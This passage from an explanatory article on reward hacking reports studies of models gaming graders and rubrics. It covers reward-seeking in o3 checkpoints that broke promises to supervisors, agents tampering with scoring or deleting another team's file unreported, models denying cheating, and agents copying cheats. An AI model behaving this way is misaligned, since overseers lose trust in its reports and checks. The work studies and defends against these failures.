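where $R$ is the share of programs that use comprehensions, and users always favour whichever style the grader does not. The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows the users and zero if the documents have no effect. Without the opposing preference, the result would be ambiguous. A model that had learned only that the grader likes comprehensions might use them because users probably like them too.

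To check the measure, the researchers trained three models, each to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly showed whom each model had learned to please.

They then applied it to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a training run that used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model followed the grader more as the run went on. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law, the gap changed comparatively little.

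A more serious test concerned honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool, and then finds that it cannot complete the task without it. In one set of documents the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other they are the other way round. The model broke its promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
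|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so documents about a grader that rewards completion changed its behaviour little. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it keep its word. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, reports a similar change in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports. A developer who saw only the 9% figure would think the model was honest, but the model might stop being honest in a setting where it had learned to expect no grading.

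These versions of o3 are unreleased, and safety training might have changed the result. The method also fine-tunes the model on false documents, which can affect it in other ways. For example, both sets of documents made the early version break far fewer promises than before, perhaps because the documents mention honesty so often.

There is evidence that newer models track how developers grade them, which is a weaker finding than evidence that they act on it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5's internal activity differed between training tasks that were easy to exploit and those that were hard to exploit. When Anthropic suppressed the internal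 pattern linked to the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so in that case the pattern affected its behaviour.

Reward-seeking is hard to train away. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward already gets full reward, so training has nothing to correct. If developers catch it cheating and penalise the cheat, it may learn only that the grader checks for that particular cheat.

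### How far learned exploits spread

The goblins spread from one personality to the rest of ChatGPT. In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on whether cheating spreads in a similar way, and Højmark and colleagues cite it as part of their evidence. Anthropic's researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's own training where those cheats worked. Once the model cheated successfully in more than 2% of attempts, it behaved worse on all six tests for other kinds of misconduct than a model trained on the same tasks with cheating discouraged.

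One explanation is that the training taught the model to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task. The measure of reward-seeking fits this. Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. Although the documents concerned harmless questions of coding style, this model's average gap in favour of the grader on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

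The effect varies between models, so results from one model family do not reliably predict results from another. A version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 that Redwood trained to cheat showed a much smaller change, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned cheating less thoroughly. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to train models to cheat habitually, using about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, which proved harder than the researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry cheating over from one coding problem to another, whereas the gpt-oss models did so much more readily after supervised fine-tuning.

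One remedy, *inoculation prompting*, is to tell the model during training that the exploit is allowed. Using the exploit then no longer breaks the instructions, so the model is less likely to learn that breaking instructions is rewarded. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial solution, because the habit of exploiting the reward can still spread in unwanted ways.

### Cheating in the newest models

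Some of the newest models cheat very little, although one might expect them to cheat the most if more reinforcement learning makes models more reward-seeking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA gives further scores in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*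 (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest scores. The table shows differences between developers more than change over time, and newer models are not always better. For example, two Google models released within a week of each other scored 8.0% and 18.6%.

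Comparisons between OpenAI's own models give better evidence of improvement. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, an independent evaluator, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with one of its standard agent setups. OpenAI later replayed more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks in simulation, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits improvements at many stages, from pretraining data to grading in reinforcement learning.

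Cheating rates from different tests are hard to compare. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found rates from 0% to 13.9% among 13 older models, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at zero. A model's rate depends on how tempting the shortcuts are and on whether the people or language models checking for cheats can recognise them. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, makes cheats easier to recognise by planting exploits in coding tasks so that a program can detect their use.

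Low rates make these models more useful, whatever the reason the models leave the tests alone. But they don't show whether the models are reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model that had learned to expect penalties for cheating in tests would also score close to zero. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test, and sided with the user. OpenAI found that by the end of training for abilities alone, a model's reasoning about oversight could be so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in a test.

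An agent's behaviour can also change when it works with others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat. Agents were then given a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had been empty. The agents were not retrained between the two problems, so the habit spread through what they had read.

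Marking a cheat as rejected in the shared record offered little protection, because most agents copied it anyway. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Developers who run teams of agents would probably do better to delete rejected cheats from the record than to leave them there with a warning.

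## Using rubrics and automatic checks in place of a learned score

A reward model has to estimate the quality of responses that nobody judged, and training exploits its errors. For some tasks, developers can use a program to check responses instead. The program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key, or run code against tests, and return 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in such checks, Gupta and Joshi (2026) credit DeepSeek-R1 with making these verifiable rewards popular. Most open reasoning models now depend on them.

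A verifiable reward takes little compute, needs no human judgements, and lets developers train for longer. If a check accepts every correct answer and rejects every incorrect one, the proxy reward equals the gold reward for correctness, so one cannot rise while the other falls.

An automatic check scores only what it measures. If it checks only the final answer, a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning earns the full reward. If the policy never solves a problem, all its attempts score 0 and training on that problem teaches it nothing. Many requests also have no answer to check. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, cite an estimate that 56.4% of language-model use is open-ended, such as creative writing, advice and explanations.

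### When the check is wrong

A check can reject a correct answer (a false rejection) or accept a wrong one (a false acceptance). For example, a program that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Gupta and Joshi found that the usual mistake depends on the kind of check:

| Check | Typical leaning | Example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that compare an answer with a key | Rejects correct answers | In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct |
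| Unit tests | Accepts wrong programs | An automated attacker got a patch known to be wrong past the tests on 28.5% of sampled software tasks |
| A language model that compares an answer with a key | Often accepts wrong answers | On one mathematics test, a model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones |

Random mistakes do less harm than one might expect. Let $a$ be the share of correct answers that the check accepts, $b$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and $c$ the share of the policy's answers that are correct. The average advantages are then

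$$\text{correct answers: }(1-c)(a-b)\qquad\qquad\text{wrong answers: }-c\,(a-b)$$

If a quarter of the answers are correct, a perfect check gives correct answers an average advantage of +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. If the check instead accepts a share $a=0.7$ of correct answers and $b=0.1$ of wrong ones, then $a-b=0.6$ and the advantages shrink to +0.45 and −0.15. Training still raises accuracy, but more slowly. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) confirmed on Python tasks that accuracy rises when $a-b$ is positive and falls when it is negative.

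In real training runs, which have a limited length, random mistakes can lower the final accuracy, although Gupta and Joshi's theory predicts that they only affect the speed of learning. With $a-b=0.3$, accuracy reached 16.0% when most mistakes were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% for a perfect check. Gupta and Joshi also cite a Llama model whose training collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed, although $a-b$ was still 0.4.

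False acceptances do the most damage when the policy can learn to cause them. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the check also accepted any response with a particular feature. When the feature was the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct check. The policy did not exploit a feature that triggered acceptance only half the time.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show how the reward can rise while correctness falls. If the check accepts a share $p$ of responses and a share $q$ of those are wrong, the share of correct responses is $p(1-q)$, assuming no false rejections. Correctness falls whenever

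$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots mean rates of change. Suppose that the check accepts 60% of responses and half of those are wrong. Raising $p$ by one percentage point adds 0.5 points of correct responses, but raising $q$ by one point removes 0.6. The growth of $q$ can feed itself, because accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses.

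Moya and colleagues tested an incomplete automatic check on a small language model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After 20 rounds of training, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

They also proved that no monitoring method can reliably detect such errors from the training record alone, which contains the prompts, the responses and the check's verdicts. The record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Someone who knows the rules can spot the errors by reading the responses, but this requires information that the check did not supply.

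Moya and colleagues therefore audited some of the accepted answers for correctness. Their correction makes the errors they found less likely, but leaves out any part of the adjustment that would change the overall acceptance rate. If the check accepts as many answers as before and fewer are wrong, more must be correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised correctness to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it to 97.2%.

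This task had one obvious shortcut, so a few audits were enough to reveal it, but real coding tasks may have many rare ones. The guarantee also assumes that the check never rejects a correct answer. If it rejects some, those answers can become rarer without the correction detecting it, and total correctness can fall.

### How a rubric becomes a number

Rubric rewards extend this approach to tasks without an answer key, by replacing one check with a list of smaller ones:

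1. Someone writes criteria for each prompt. Doctors wrote those in HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, but for training developers usually have a language model write them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, told GPT-4.1 to write yes-or-no criteria that each test one thing and contain the information needed to mark them. "Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" qualifies, and "mentions the capital of Canada" does not.
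2. The writer gives each criterion a weight. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, 3 means that the user would be frustrated if the response failed it, and 1 means that the user would hardly care.
3. A second language model, the judge, reads each response and marks every criterion as met or not met.
4. A program combines the marks into one number, and training compares that number across responses to the same prompt.

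Some rubrics give faults a negative weight. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

Suppose a developer writes four criteria for judging replies to the person who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation. The first reply is the sympathetic one from Lambert's example, which suggests a single practice run and some rest. The second reply, which is not from Lambert's example, expresses sympathy, recommends a practice run, lists fifteen breathing and relaxation exercises, mentions seeing a doctor, and tells the person to stay up until they know the script by heart.

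| Criterion | Weight | Sympathetic reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges that this is stressful | 2 | Met | Met |
| Suggests a practice run | 3 | Met | Met |
| Gives at least three ways to calm down | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests seeing a doctor if the anxiety keeps returning | 1 | Not met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **5/8 = 0.63** | **8/8 = 1** |

The long reply is worse because it gives the person too many exercises and would have them lose a night's sleep. Yet the judge marked every criterion in the table correctly. Adding the criterion "advises losing sleep" with a weight of −3, the largest in the scheme, would only tie the two replies at 8/11, and the long reply would still lose no points for its length.

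### Judge error and missing criteria in medicine and science

A policy can raise a rubric reward in two unwanted ways: by getting credit for criteria it hasn't met, or by meeting the criteria while getting worse in ways they don't cover. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured each separately. In separate runs, they trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts and on about 19,800 science prompts. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and weak, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

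A panel of three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same responses against the same criteria, so any difference in the marks came from the judges. On the starting model's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in each field.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

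| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training with the weak judge, the policy was mostly learning how to get undeserved credit. In medicine, its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed near that level. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge's errors at a similarly increasing rate.

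The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake. In 36% of these cases, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the response did not state, and in 29%, it accepted a related statement in place of the required one.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied how such errors grow in a controlled experiment. They added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever a response had a particular feature, such as self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation tended to start sooner when the feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. Training on medical prompts with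 the self-praise bonus lowered the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without the panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. Across the four runs, this probability had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward. With the weak judge, it peaked partway through training, while the training reward kept rising.

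To look for criteria missing from the rubric, they compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the original model on 500 prompts. The panel chose the better response once with the rubric and once without it. In the 432 cases where neither method produced a tie, the panel preferred the trained policy 373 times with the rubric, but preferred the original model 355 times without it.

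The judges without the rubric also rated each quality from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | **+1.07** |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, while only 8.6% concerned avoiding faults. During training, responses went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criteria to meeting 42.5%, but met a slightly smaller share of the second kind. They also became almost three times as long. Longer responses made more claims, and so more wrong ones, though the proportion of wrong claims was almost unrelated to how many of these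 criteria a response met.

A better judge helped with part of this problem. When the strong judge replaced the weak one in training, overall quality fell roughly half as much in medicine, and by 0.31 points instead of 1.65 in science. But even in science, judges without a rubric preferred the trained policy only 37.6% of the time.

The instructions to these judges may have exaggerated the difference. The judges had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, which is reasonable for medical advice but favours the original model's style. No doctors made the overall comparison, and each configuration had only one training run. The direction of the result is still convincing, because all three panel members separately reported higher completeness and lower factual correctness, conciseness and relevance.

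### Three repairs

Zhang and colleagues improve the criteria themselves. They argue that a rubric most needs to be accurate about the best responses, because training moves the policy toward them. If the original policy's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the KL penalty has $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy draws 63% of its responses from the tenth that originally scored highest, so mistakes about poor responses have little effect.

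One method collects strong responses from several models, scores them with the current rubric, and shows the top two to GPT-4.1, which writes criteria to distinguish them. In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and both scored 18 out of 20. A new criterion required the answer to recommend an urgent scan. After this and other changes to the rubric, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

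Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep the criteria unchanged but ignore a random 30% to 50% of them at each training step. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria. Dropping criteria at random makes it harder for the model to gain reward from a trick that satisfies one criterion.

Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being left out, both lead by 2 points on average. But the standard deviation is 2 points for the first response and 1 for the second, so the response that leads on more criteria gets a steadier signal. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition rather than a proven explanation. They got even better results by dropping similar criteria together, so that a response could not keep earning reward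 for the same trick through a near-duplicate of a dropped criterion.

Motwani and colleagues introduce the criteria one at a time. In their story-writing task, they add one every 100 training steps and give it half the total weight, while the older criteria share the rest. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair of responses on each criterion, and a response's reward is the weighted share of comparisons it wins. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons.

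| Repair | Measure | Ordinary rubric | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria from the best responses | Win rate on health questions against Qwen3-8B | 21.7% | 34.4% |
| | HealthBench score | 0.300 | 0.351 |
| Dropping about half the criteria | Late score on HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| | Late score on science questions | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Curriculum with pairwise judging | Win rate on stories against the original model | 57.5% | 73.9% |
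| | Improvement on HealthBench | 8.3% | 14.6% |

These experiments used different models and judges, so the results in the table can't be used to rank the repairs. For the first row, GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the win rate, so the HealthBench result is better evidence than that win rate.

Dropping rubric criteria mostly slows the decline in scores late in training. Runs without dropout peaked at 31.2 and 67.5, higher than the late scores of runs with dropout, so stopping at the right time would have helped more. Dropout is therefore useful mainly when developers can't tell when to stop.

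Motwani and colleagues also tested random dropping, which gives the only direct comparison. Random dropping won 65.7% of story comparisons, against 73.9% for their full method. But the full method also used pairwise judging, which won 69.6% without any curriculum, while a curriculum without pairwise judging won only 55.7%. On HealthBench, the curriculum alone produced nearly all the gain (13.4% out of 14.6%). Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can reliably mark a single response on "lists all side effects", but that "has a clear plot structure" is easier to judge by comparing responses.

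None of the three repairs reliably adds a missing penalty to a rubric. Comparing two excellent answers may never reveal a fault that neither has, and dropping or reordering criteria doesn't add new ones. Writing penalties during training can fill the gap, but only after the fault has appeared.

### Reward models that reason before scoring

A *generative reward model* is a language model that writes an assessment before it gives a score or verdict. It can work through a calculation or go through a rubric item by item, and developers can read its reasons.

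Developers can also train a grading model with verifiable rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected marks from several leading models for each criterion and treated the median as the correct mark. They rewarded their model for valid formatting and for matching the median, and it reached 95.0% accuracy on new examples. The training did not check the written reasoning, so the model could give the right mark for a bad reason. This matters because one of two equally accurate judges ruined the policy in Lai and colleagues' experiment.

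Yu and colleagues also limit how much the model has to judge. If a program can check a criterion about an image, such as the time on a clock, the model only copies the relevant value from the response, and the program compares it with the answer. The model isn't given the answer or the image, so it can't use them to fill in something the response left out. On 15 tests with questions about images, this method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than checking only the final answer.

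A judge that writes out its reasons can still be easy to exploit. Gupta and Joshi report tests in which language-model judges often accepted responses that contained only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase and no answer. The average acceptance rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. When developers used a vulnerable judge as the reward, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

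In one study from the survey, simple patterns fooled generative judges up to 77.9% of the time, while models that gave a score directly resisted them. Models also learned to exploit a generative judge during training, but not a direct-scoring one. These tests used questions with known answers, so they don't show that direct scoring is safer for advice or stories. They do give developers a reason to test a judge on empty and meaningless responses before training with it. Adding more judges helps only a little, since nine leading judges in another study provided about as much information as two independent ones.

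### Written criteria or learned preferences

Supporters of rubrics say that written criteria make the reward transparent. A developer can see which criterion gave a response its points, ask an expert whether that criterion is right, and change it without collecting new comparisons. Rubrics also need less data. Zhang and colleagues used at most 5,000 prompts per field, whereas the best learned reward models train on millions of comparisons, more than most specialist fields can supply.

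The argument for learning from preferences is that people recognise qualities they cannot list. A reader may like a story's rhythm, or find a counsellor's reply cold, without being able to write a criterion that a judge could apply. Mahmoud and colleagues' results support this, since the same three models detected problems without the rubric that they missed when using it. But a learned score does not show what it rewards, so length, confident wording or flattery can raise it without anyone having chosen to reward them.

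Zhang and colleagues compared the two directly on health questions, with GPT-4.1 supplying both the preferences and the criteria:

| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Learned from comparisons of the policy's responses | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Learned from those and a stronger model's responses | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric refined on the best responses | 34.4% | 0.351 |

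A carefully written rubric clearly outperformed a learned score, but a hastily written one did not. The learned scores were trained on only 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, so a larger dataset might have narrowed the gap. The experiment also used medical questions, whose important points are relatively easy to list.

Zhang and colleagues also describe rubrics as harder to game, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that rubrics are transparent. When policies are trained on ordinary rubrics, their quality rises and then falls, as it does with learned scores. How soon it falls depends on the judge and on what the criteria leave out.

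The choice therefore depends mainly on how much of the intended objective someone can write down:

| Task | Most suitable reward | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a definite answer, or code with thorough tests | Automatic check | Audit some accepted and some rejected answers |
| Reports with required facts or formats | Automatic checks for those parts and a rubric for the rest | Hide the right answers from the model that extracts values |
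| Medical or scientific explanations | Expert rubric with a strong judge | Give errors and padding real weight, and compare whole answers without the rubric |
| Stories, tone and emotional support | Learned preferences or pairwise judging | Collect new human comparisons as the policy changes |

Many tasks need both kinds of reward. A weighted average of the two can let a charming style make up for a dangerous mistake. Yu and colleagues instead treat some criteria as essential and set the whole reward to zero if a response clearly fails one. If "does not advise losing sleep" were essential, the long reply to the nervous speaker would score 0, however many exercises it listed. A learned preference could then choose among the replies that pass, though the essential criteria protect only against faults that someone thought to list.
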